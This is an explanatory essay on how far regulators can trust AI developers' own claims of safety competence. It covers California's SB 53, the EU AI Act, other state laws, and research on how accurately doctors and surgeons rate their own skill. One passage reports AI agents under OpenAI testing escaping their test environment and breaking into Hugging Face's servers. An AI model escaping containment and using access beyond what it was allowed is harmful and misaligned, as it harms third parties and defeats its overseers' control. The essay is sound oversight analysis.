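# Self-attested safety competence in AI developers: how far regulators can rely on it

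## What it means for a developer to vouch for its own safety competence

Self-attestation is an organisation's formal statement to a regulator or the public that it meets some requirement, made without an outside check. Manufacturers of many ordinary goods vouch for them in this way. AI developers now do the same, and rules in California and the European Union rely on their statements. Some of these statements concern a product, while others concern the developer's safety competence, meaning the ability of the company and its staff to find, measure and limit the dangers of the AI systems they build. A regulator who receives such a statement must decide how much weight to give it, usually while knowing less about the system than the people who signed it.

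In the simplest case, a company about to release a new AI model sends a regulator a letter signed by its head of safety, whose main sentence is "Our safety testing is adequate." The regulator could file the letter and do nothing more, ask for the test records, hire someone to repeat the tests, or try to delay the release. Each option takes more resources than the one before it, and she has other letters to review.

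In February 2026, California's attorney general faced the question of how far to rely on a developer's word about its own safety practices. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had just released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's own Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards that the framework requires at that level. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. An OpenAI spokesperson told a magazine that the company was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). This was not a signed statement, but it raised much the same problem for the state. The attorney general's office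 would not say whether it was investigating.

Regulators have good reason to start from what frontier developers say about their own safety. These companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, hold much of the relevant expertise, and their account is likely to be the best-informed one a regulator can get. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a response to that fact, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get the power to verify their claims. Verification is weaker in some places than in others. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's framework.

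### Not knowing, not saying, and saying nothing definite

The head of safety may believe everything in the letter and still be wrong. An attestation normally rests on a self-assessment, a person's or organisation's own judgement of its skill or performance, and people can misjudge themselves in good faith. The OpenAI dispute was partly about this problem. The company argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the extra safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess that ability and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This disagreement could have arisen without anyone lying, because a team that lacks a good test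 for a danger will often also lack a good way to notice how poor its substitute is.

The signer may also know of a problem and leave it out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a weakness of companies' internal evaluations, separate from developers' limited understanding of their own systems. The people who decide whether a model is too risky to release are also competing on capability, speed and market position, and the paper describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. A company can leave out a problem without writing anything false, for example by reporting the tests that went well and omitting one it stopped halfway.

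A regulator often cannot tell from outside whether a developer missed a safety problem or knew about it and said nothing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the escape. This wording covers both possibilities, because OpenAI could only have ignored signs it had seen. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Ignorance and silence can also reinforce each other. A company that expects bad results from a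 test has some reason not to run it, and its head of safety can then sign an attestation in good faith.

A letter can also mislead because it is too vague to be true or false. "Adequate" has no meaning until someone settles what the tests should detect, how reliably, and what counts as enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that developers make such choices themselves (what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive, when to stop testing) and that nobody requires them to disclose that these are choices. OpenAI, for example, called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous" and said that the safeguards applied only where high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. If OpenAI is right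 about the wording, "we comply" is true on one reading and false on the other, and testing the model cannot settle which reading is correct.

A second dispute, in September 2026, concerned a much more definite promise. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published that May, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had assigned no tiers in any major release since. OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The parties may still disagree about what the law requires, but anyone can check the published safety reports for the tiers. It is harder to check whether a published tier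 is right, and that again raises the question of how skilled whoever assigned it is.

These failings call for different responses. The threat of a fine gives a dishonest signer a reason to disclose what she knows. It has less effect on a signer who is sincere but mistaken, though it may push her to check more carefully before signing. An independent test can expose either failing, but only if the claim in the letter is specific enough for a result to contradict it.

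### Whose competence, and how it differs from process and result

When a developer vouches for its own safety competence, "competence" can refer to a person, a team or the whole company. A competent person can, for example, design a test that draws out a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. Several such people may still make a poor team if none of them knows any biology or if those with doubts keep quiet. Brundage and colleagues point to research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams censor their own doubts and explain warnings away together. The company's competence also depends on things its testers don't control, including how well it protects its models from theft, how many days the testers get before a launch, and whether anyone with authority will delay the launch if the testers object.

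Good evidence about one level is easy to mistake for evidence about another. Brundage and colleagues use the term abstraction error for judging a whole system or company from one component studied in isolation. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe, even if the cord meets the standard.

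People at different levels of a company may know different things about its safety testing. A tester may know that a colleague cut a test short, her manager may suspect it, and the executive who signs the letter vouching for the company's safety competence may have heard nothing. The executive is then sincere, even though the company, in any ordinary sense of the word, knew about the shortened test.

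Competence also differs from following a process and from achieving a result. Carnahan and Phelps describe separate kinds of certification for persons, management systems and products. In a food factory, for example, a worker can pass a food safety exam, an outside body can audit the factory's procedures and check that staff follow them, and a laboratory can test a jar from today's batch. None of these can replace the others, because a skilled person may work in a factory with careless procedures, a factory may faithfully follow procedures written for the wrong hazard, and a jar may test clean by luck.

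OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex combined claims about process, results and competence. It said the model had "completed our full testing and governance process" and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on the substitute tests. It also said internal experts had confirmed this result, but the spokesperson offered no evidence of their competence, on which the value of their confirmation depends. Results are particularly weak evidence of competence when the harm is rare and severe, because even most careless developers can be expected to go a year without a disaster.

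### First-party, second-party and third-party assessment

A conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether something meets its requirements. Specialists classify these assessments by who does the checking, and the textbook chapter *Conformity assessment activities* (2016) gives everyday examples. In first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product, as when a factory's quality-control laboratory tests samples from the production line. In second-party assessment, the customer checks it, as when a buyer sends an inspector to the factory before placing an order. In third-party assessment, someone who is neither the maker nor the customer checks it, as when an independent laboratory tests toys for heavy metals.

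A developer's statement that it is competent in safety is a first-party attestation. The closest equivalent in product regulation is the supplier's declaration of conformity, whereas a certificate always comes from a third party. Carnahan and Phelps explain that a supplier may base its declaration on its own testing or on work that others did on its behalf, so a first-party statement can rest on third-party evidence. They add that a declaration is generally used when the consequences of nonconformity are low, when there are suitable penalties, "and/or" when there is some way to take bad products off the market. A dangerous AI model would fail the first condition, but the "and/or" leaves room to argue that strong penalties or a working means of withdrawal could make up for that.

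Papers on AI auditing define second-party and third-party audits differently. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which covers the design of AI audits, defines a second-party audit as one carried out by a contractual counterparty or someone the counterparty hires, for instance by a public agency checking a system it plans to buy. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), which covers audits under EU law, defines second-party auditors as contractors working with the developer, including large accounting firms, and third parties as organisations that have no contract with the developer. An accounting firm that a developer pays to examine its safety testing is therefore a third party in the product-safety sense but a second party under the stricter 2024 definition. A regulator who reads "third-party audit" in a letter still has to ask who chose the auditor and who paid.

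### What a correlation measures, and what it leaves out

Much of the evidence on whether people can judge their own skill consists of correlations, which are easy to misread. The table shows five invented safety testers who each took a test marked out of 100 and estimated their own score.

| Tester | Measured skill | Self-rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| Boris | 40 | 60 | +20 |
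| Carla | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Deepak | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Ewa | 70 | 90 | +20 |

A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together in a straight line. At 1 they move in perfect step, at 0 there is no linear relation, and at −1 one falls exactly as the other rises. With x for skill, y for self-rating, and a bar for the average of each, the formula is:

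r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Amina's skill is 20 points below the group's average of 50, and her self-rating is 20 points below the group's average of 70. Multiplying the two differences gives 400. The other four testers contribute 100, 0, 100 and 400, for a total of 1,000. The formula's denominator, which is the largest total that scores with this much spread could produce, is also 1,000. So r is exactly 1, although all five testers overrated themselves by 20 points. Subtracting the averages removes the overrating, because adding 20 points to every self-rating also raises the average by 20 and leaves each rating's distance from it unchanged.

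The average gap, here +20, is the bias. Ernst, Prinz-Weiß and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers’ self-efficacy*, define bias as the signed difference between a self-assessment and an outside criterion, so a positive figure means overconfidence. People can mistake correlation for agreement whenever they compare two measurements. *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* gives the example of a heart-rate method that always reads ten beats a minute too high, so it correlates perfectly with an accurate method but never agrees with it. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, likewise distinguish raters who put images in the same order from raters who give them the same scores.

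Which figure a reader needs depends on the decision. Someone choosing the best two testers from this group could rely on the self-ratings alone and would correctly pick Deepak and Ewa. A regulator usually needs to know whether a developer has reached a required level, because that is what an attestation claims. Suppose the pass mark is 60. Four of the five testers pass by their own ratings, but only two pass by measurement. Half of the claims to have passed are therefore false, even though the group's self-ratings correlate perfectly with skill.

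Self-ratings can also be unbiased on average and still be uninformative. If the same five people had rated themselves 60, 40, 50, 40 and 60, the gaps would average zero, but the correlation would also be zero, so the ratings would be useless for telling the strong testers from the weak. Real groups fall between these invented ones, and the correlations researchers find among doctors and other professionals are well below 1.

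Both figures describe groups, and both require an external measure, meaning a test, observation or record from someone other than the party being judged. The regulator with one letter has only one self-rating. If earlier measurements had shown that signers of such letters overrate themselves by about 20 points, she could subtract 20. Without those measurements, she cannot distinguish Deepak's 80 from the 80 of someone who would score 80 on the test.

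## What current AI rules let developers attest for themselves

AI rules require developers to produce declarations of conformity, safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports. Few require a signed statement that the developer's safety testing is adequate, but most of these documents contain some judgement of that kind. How a regulator can use such a document depends on who signed it, what evidence the signer has to keep, and who has the right to see that evidence. The European Union and the American states differ a good deal on these points, and several of the best-known duties have not yet taken effect.

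### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act places most of its product requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists many high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. For nearly all the listed uses, the provider (the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name) carries out the conformity assessment itself.

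The Act calls this procedure internal control, and no outside body takes part in it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, gives the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the system satisfies the rules on matters such as risk management, data and accuracy. It also verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.

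The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, which must state that it is issued under the provider's "sole responsibility" and give the signer's name and function. National authorities can ask for a copy for ten years, and for most listed uses a copy also goes into a public EU database. An authority that doubts the declaration can examine the technical file supporting it, which includes test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. But the file reflects many of the provider's own choices. The Act requires testing against thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose" and remaining risk that "is judged to be acceptable". Under internal control, the provider sets those thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

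The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. Their providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. AI in products such as lifts and medical devices goes through the assessment procedure in the law for that product.

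Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, may examine the documentation behind a provider's declaration and the data used for training and testing. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. For most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the supervisor is now the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. If a frontier developer sold its own CV-sorting tool, the AI Office would supervise it. The Commission may also move listed uses from internal control, in which providers assess themselves, to outside assessment by notified bodies. When it does, it must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to take over.

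A provider can also decide, without anyone's agreement, that the high-risk requirements do not apply to its system. Article 6 allows this for a listed use if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A company that sells recruitment software might argue that its tool merely sorts incoming files by type. A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. The provider must write down its reasoning before launch, register the system, and show the reasoning to national authorities if they ask. An authority with "sufficient reason" to think the classification wrong must investigate, but it may struggle to find such a reason if it has seen only a database entry. This classification matters more than the declaration of conformity, because a provider that classifies its system as not high-risk never has to sign the declaration.

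The EU AI Act does not yet require any provider to attest that a high-risk system complies. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. It moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also softened the Article 4 duty on staff AI literacy. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the legislators' reasons for the delay. The technical standards that providers would use to assess themselves were late, and so were the national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment needed to check their work. Most systems already on sale when the rules start will stay outside them until their design changes significantly.

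### General-purpose models and the EU code of practice

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has high-impact capabilities, which puts it in the "systemic risk" category. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides, unlike under Article 6.

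Providers of these models must evaluate them, partly by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, but the Act does not require outside evaluators. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. Companies can follow this voluntary code to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive evidence that they comply. A company that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

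A company that signs the code writes a safety framework in which it defines tiers of risk, states and justifies its criteria for accepting a risk, describes the safeguards each tier would need, and estimates when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The duty to justify the criteria partly answers Martino Lena's complaint that developers need not disclose which parts of a safety claim are their own choices. The company must give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it. Before putting a model on the market, the company carries out a full risk assessment, decides whether the risks are acceptable by its own criteria, and reports to the AI Office.

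At least every twelve months, and sooner after events such as a serious incident, the company reviews its own framework. It must assess whether the framework is adequate for its models and whether the company has followed it, and record any departures and the reasons for them. Such a record could be awkward for the company, and a regulator might learn more from it than from a general statement of compliance. But the record depends on staff noticing departures and being willing to write them down.

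According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Appendix 3.5 of the code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, with two exemptions. A model is exempt if the company can show that it is "similarly safe" to another model already shown to comply. A company is also exempt if it cannot find a suitably qualified evaluator. Both exemptions are sensible, because evaluators are scarce and repeating an evaluation on a near-identical model would waste their time. However, the company makes the case for each exemption, so the AI Office may have to assess a claim about similarity or a failed search before it gets an outsider's view of the model.

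The AI Office can check what developers attest by requesting documents and further information. If these are not enough to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can also investigate systemic risks directly, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can then request safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers make European self-attestation considerably easier to check than the American version, at least on paper.

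### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models (general models that others can build on) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties and must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company assesses "catastrophic risk", broadly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers safeguards, protection against theft of the model, internal governance and the use of outside evaluators.

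The company then makes three kinds of report. When it releases a new frontier model, it publishes a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and states how far third-party evaluators were involved. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from using its own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. It also reports to the same office, within 15 days, any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

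SB 53 lets the company redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety if it keeps the unredacted information for five years. The attorney general can investigate and sue, and employees have protected channels for raising concerns. But the law does not give the state a power like the Commission's to evaluate models directly, and the state mostly receives the company's own summaries of tests it chose.

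Much of a company's legal risk under SB 53 therefore depends on how it words its own framework. The law lists the subjects a framework must address but lets the company set the thresholds, so a company that promises little has fewer commitments it could break. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on this kind of wording. A precise framework carries more legal risk because it gives outsiders more to check, as the missing risk tiers did in September. The public can at least see and criticise a vague framework, and that pressure may have some effect.

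New York and Illinois have followed California closely. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires developers to have their compliance audited. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Illinois law takes effect in stages from the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The duties to disclose information to the state and protect whistleblowers begin first, and the framework and audit duties for large developers begin in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three laws together to act as a national standard, because developers of advanced models operate in all three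 states.

An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary arrangement under which the federal government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. This access could let officials test a model themselves instead of reading about the developer's tests, but only if the developer agrees.

### Self-assessment in twenty other jurisdictions

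Rules well beyond Europe and America commonly rely on the developer's own judgement. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in places that host no frontier developer, including Britain, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the EU. They found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, as of 30 July 2026. Ninety of these, about two thirds, include self-assessment as a method, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions allow either and count towards both figures.

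These figures count provisions, so a sentence of guidance counts as much as an article of law, and jurisdictions that write longer documents count for more. New South Wales alone supplied 13 of Australia's 25 provisions. Many of the 90 provisions concern organisations that use AI, not those that build it. The figures are good evidence of what rule-writers choose by default, but they do not measure how much of the world's AI goes unchecked.

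The legal force of these provisions may matter more than the proportion. Only six of the 136 are binding law. In their detailed results, Schwab and colleagues find that two of those six, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require developers to evaluate their models, although their abstract attributes such a binding duty only to the EU. Most provisions that name safety testing don't set a threshold for passing, so a developer can truthfully report that it tested its model without specifying what counts as "adequate".

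Among provisions on assessing systemic risk, 65 percent expressly do not require anyone to share the result with a named authority, so a developer can assess its own risks without attesting to the result. Public testing bodies fill part of this gap. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but it has no statutory mandate and sees only the models that companies choose to submit. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

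### The case for relying on developers

There are serious arguments for letting developers attest for themselves. The fullest recent defence is the "trust but verify" case that Ziosi and co-authors make for SB 53, building on an earlier expert report to California. They argue first that a regulator who wrote the tests without developers' expertise could easily require the wrong ones.

Testing methods also change faster than rules can. Ziosi and co-writers describe an evidence dilemma in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those who wait may leave society open to serious harm. A law that fixed today's tests might oblige developers to keep running them after they had stopped being useful for newer models. The EU code reflects the same concern. Samwald and colleagues write that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge", and they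 want the code to recognise developers that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

Regulators are also short of people. The EU has just delayed its high-risk rules, partly because national authorities and assessment arrangements were not in place. If every CV-sorting tool and credit-scoring system needed an outside assessment before launch, providers would have to wait, and the few qualified assessors would spend much of their time on products that pose little danger. Self-assessment lets an authority keep its staff for the doubtful cases. It also makes clear that the provider is responsible, since a provider that signs an EU declaration cannot later say that an inspector approved the product.

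The last argument is that frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports will build up into a record that lawmakers did not have before. Lawmakers can use it to compare how several companies define the same danger, see which commitments companies break, and write firmer rules where the evidence supports them. On this view, SB 53 helps lawmakers learn what to regulate, and Ziosi and co-authors say it should not be the last step. Some contributors have since joined organisations that the law concerns. One author now works at Anthropic, another is at California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser is at OpenAI. They did the work before moving, and the moves do not make their reasoning wrong, but readers may want to know about them.

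Critics object that companies are assessing their own models. The people who know most about a model also gain most from releasing it. Companies' expertise is an argument for letting them write the tests, but a state that knows too little to write a good test may also be unable to tell when a company's summary describes a bad one.

Defenders answer that the design relies on government verification as well as trust. Checking a test is often easier than inventing one, so an official who could never have devised a test for cyberattack skills can still hire someone to rerun it, or ask why two companies got different results from similar models. The realistic alternative may be no information at all, or detailed rules that soon go out of date.

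This answer holds to the extent that the checking happens. The AI Office has the legal powers it needs. California has much less to work with, and Ziosi et al. themselves say that the state must strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The argument about learning has a similar weakness, because lawmakers learn only from what companies must report. Schwab et al. cite a comparison of Californian and EU incident rules that found no duty to report near misses, which may be the most instructive events in a field with few disasters. Under the EU code, a near miss may be a reason for a company to review its framework, but the company conducts that review itself.

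How far a regulator can rely on these documents also depends on the type of claim. A single framework or report can contain a date, a description of a procedure and a judgment about whether a risk is acceptable, and each needs a different kind of check. Developers seldom have to state outright that their safety staff are competent. That claim is usually implied by words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art", which makes it easy to miss.

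| Kind of claim | Examples in the EU | Examples in US state laws | What could show it to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Training used more than 10²⁵ operations; a serious incident took place | The company has published a framework; an outside evaluator took part | Company records, computer logs, the evaluator's own account |
| Process | The provider completed each step of internal control; a signatory kept to its framework | The company followed its published framework | Dated test reports, interviews with staff, whistleblowers |
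| Competence | The framework is "state-of-the-art"; the risk assessment is appropriate | The company can recognise a catastrophic risk in its own models (implied) | Outside experts who repeat the work, or tests of the team on problems with known answers |
| Outcome | The system is accurate enough for its purpose; the remaining risk is acceptable | Safeguards keep catastrophic risk low | Independent tests of the system, or harm after release |

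## How closely doctors' and other professionals' self-ratings match measured skill

Researchers have long compared doctors' ratings of their own competence with their measured skill. In most American states, doctors must take continuing education to keep their licences, and they largely choose the courses themselves. A doctor who misjudges her weak points is therefore likely to choose the wrong courses.

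These studies cover individuals, many of them trainees, who generally had little to gain by overstating their skill to a researcher. A company's statement about its safety competence usually combines several people's judgments, which may improve its accuracy. But a product launch may also depend on the statement, and that pressure probably makes it less accurate. The medical evidence is therefore most useful for showing how well sincere people can judge their own skill.

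### What a review of doctors found

In 2006, Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues published a systematic review, *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*. They screened 725 articles for studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an external measure, such as an exam, an observed procedure or a check of patient records. At least half of each study's participants had to be practising doctors, residents (doctors in specialist training) or similar professionals. Seventeen studies met the criteria, and three of them used two external measures each, which made 20 comparisons. Thirteen comparisons showed little, no or an inverse relation between self-rating and measured skill, and the other seven showed a positive relation.

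Two of the 13 illustrate the negative results. Leopold and colleagues (2005) asked 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants how confident they were in injecting a knee joint, and tested them on a simulated knee. The correlation between confidence and performance was −0.25, so the more confident clinicians tended to do slightly worse. After a training course, their confidence matched their skill somewhat better, but they were still overconfident. Stern and colleagues (1995) asked 62 residents to rate their ability to appraise research critically, and compared the ratings with how well they appraised a journal article that experts had already reviewed. The correlation was 0.15, too weak to distinguish from chance in a group of that size.

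Fernandez and colleagues (2004) asked 48 family doctors and general internists to rate their language skills and their effectiveness with patients from other cultures. Doctors who rated themselves highly tended to have more satisfied patients, with an odds ratio of 5.25. An odds ratio above 1 means that a good result was more likely among those with high self-ratings. With so few doctors, the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.59 to 17.27. Woods and colleagues (2004) asked 178 primary care and emergency doctors how comfortable they were with diagnosing smallpox, and tested them with case descriptions and photographs. Doctors who were more comfortable also made better diagnoses, with an odds ratio of 2.2.

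The tally of 13 against 7 is rough because it counts every comparison equally, whatever its size. A study of 12 residents contributes two comparisons, while a study of 414 specialists contributes one. Some of the seven positive results are also less reassuring than they sound. One comes from a study by Robbins and colleagues, in which doctors who believed they were better at detecting patients' hidden emotions were less accurate than their colleagues. In the study of 414 specialists, which concerned the diagnosis of child sexual abuse, self-described experts matched the agreed expert judgments more often than other doctors did, but up to 20 percent of them still disagreed with the expert consensus on a diagnosis. A regulator would have reason to worry about that 20 percent, even though the self-ratings were informative on average.

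Davis and colleagues reported several weaknesses in the studies they reviewed. Many used unpiloted questionnaires or tests, and two did not identify their statistical tests. Nine gave no useful description of the people who declined to take part. In most of the studies, nothing prevented the external assessors from knowing the self-ratings, which could have made agreement look better than it was. The studies measured such different things that the reviewers did not calculate an average. They acknowledged that the evidence could be called inadequate, but thought it consistent enough to conclude that doctors have a limited ability to assess themselves. That conclusion seems fair, although a count of positive and negative results cannot show how limited the ability is.

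### Which skills people judge best

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) gives an average for a much broader population. It combines 22 meta-analyses, each of which pooled earlier studies of students, employees, athletes or other groups. The mean correlation between self-rated and measured ability was 0.29. All 22 results were positive, so self-ratings carried some information in every field, but usually not much. Squaring 0.29 gives about 0.08, which means that differences in self-ratings statistically account for about 8 percent of the variation in measured performance. Converting such a correlation into the probability that a particular claim is true requires a further calculation.

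| What people rated | Mean r | Meta-analyses behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| All abilities | 0.29 | 22 |
| Language competence | 0.63 | 1 |
| Academic ability | 0.33 | 7 |
| Vocational skills | 0.26 | 6 |
| Medical skills | 0.22 | 1 |
| Nonverbal skills | 0.09 | 1 |
| A specific ability / ability in general | 0.28 / 0.18 | 7 |
| A simple task / a complex task | 0.32 / 0.20 | 2 |
| A familiar task / an unfamiliar task | 0.32 / 0.26 | 2 |

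Some of these figures rest on little evidence. The figure for medical skills comes from a single meta-analysis of medical students, and the figures for simple and complex tasks come from two meta-analyses, one of memory and one of performance at work. Zell and Krizan also did not test whether the differences between paired figures were larger than chance would produce. The overall average is much more reliable than any of these differences.

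Feedback may explain much of the pattern. People who speak a foreign language badly find out quickly, because listeners misunderstand them and there is usually a right answer to what a word means. Nonverbal skill includes judging from someone's face whether he is lying, and people seldom learn whether they judged correctly. Specific ratings may be more accurate than general ones because people can define a general ability in a way that flatters them. Someone rating his athleticism can think mainly of the sports he is good at, but he has less freedom when rating his free throws.

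The feedback doctors receive is often poor as well. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, point out that a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis may never hear about it, because the patient recovers anyway, goes to another clinic or dies. The feedback people do get can mislead them, since colleagues and managers often praise out of politeness.

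Poor measurement is a competing but partial explanation. Complex skills are harder to score than simple ones, and scoring errors lower a correlation even when people judge themselves accurately. Self-ratings correlated more strongly with objective tests (0.30) than with the opinions of supervisors and coaches (0.22). In the ten meta-analyses that also reported figures corrected for measurement error, the correction raised the average correlation only from 0.27 to 0.35.

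People who rated themselves after a test were hardly more accurate (0.29) than people who rated themselves before it (0.27). Taking a test apparently teaches people little about their ability until they learn their score, which suggests that practice alone may not be enough to make self-ratings accurate.

Safety teams at AI developers do some work that gives quick feedback and some that gives little or none. An engineer who builds a filter against dangerous requests can run a thousand known attacks through it and count the failures the same afternoon. A colleague who concludes that a model lacks some dangerous ability may not learn for months, or ever, that a better test would have found it. If accurate self-rating depends on feedback, the engineer's opinion of her own work deserves more weight than the colleague's opinion of his. Safety competence as a whole is broad and complex, and feedback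 on it comes slowly, so it resembles the abilities that people judge poorly in themselves.

### Surgeons and surgical trainees

A recent experiment tested experts on a task that gives them almost no feedback. A cochlear implant restores hearing through a thin strand of electrodes that the surgeon slides into the inner ear, and rough handling can destroy the hearing the patient still has. In *Quantifying Soft‐Surgery in Cochlear Implantation*, Aebischer, Mantokoudis and colleagues (2026) had 30 internationally recognised specialists each insert implants into two artificial ears. Instruments recorded force, pressure and movement, and the researchers combined six measures into one score for gentleness. After each insertion, the surgeon rated its gentleness from 1 to 10.

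The ratings had no detectable relation to the scores (Spearman's rank correlation, rho = −0.08). The surgeons also could not tell which of their two insertions had gone better (rho = 0.07), even when they rated one at least three points above the other. Aebischer and colleagues think surgeons miss the relevant events because the peaks of force are often too weak for a human hand to feel.

A hospital could have learned more by asking surgeons how many implantations they had done than by asking how gentle they were. Surgeons who had done fewer than 50 in their careers scored significantly worse than the others, although scores were broadly similar above that number. The experiment used models instead of patients, and correlations tend to be weaker in a group made up entirely of specialists than in a mixed one. But these specialists' results varied widely, so there were real differences for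 them to notice.

Joosten, Hillemans and colleagues (2022) seem at first to have found the opposite in *The feasibility and benefit of unsupervised at-home training*. Their 38 participants, mostly medical students, had never performed keyhole surgery. They practised suturing at home for two weeks using a wooden box fitted with instruments and a tablet camera, and filmed a test before and after. Each participant scored both of their tests on a structured checklist covering instrument handling, tissue handling and errors. An expert scored the same videos without knowing the self-ratings. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.77.

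But that figure combines the tests before and after training. The trainees improved a great deal, and both they and the expert could see it, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Within the first test, the correlation was only 0.07, and within the second it was 0.30, so the trainees' scores for themselves were a poor guide to which of them were good. The trainees also scored themselves lower than the expert did.

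The correlations of 0.77 and −0.08 differ for at least two reasons. First, the trainees were comparing clumsy first attempts with much better later ones, a larger difference than the specialists had to detect among skilled performances. Second, the trainees judged visible steps against written criteria, whereas the specialists gave a single number for forces they mostly could not feel. The size of the improvement probably matters more, because the same checklist produced almost no correlation within the first test.

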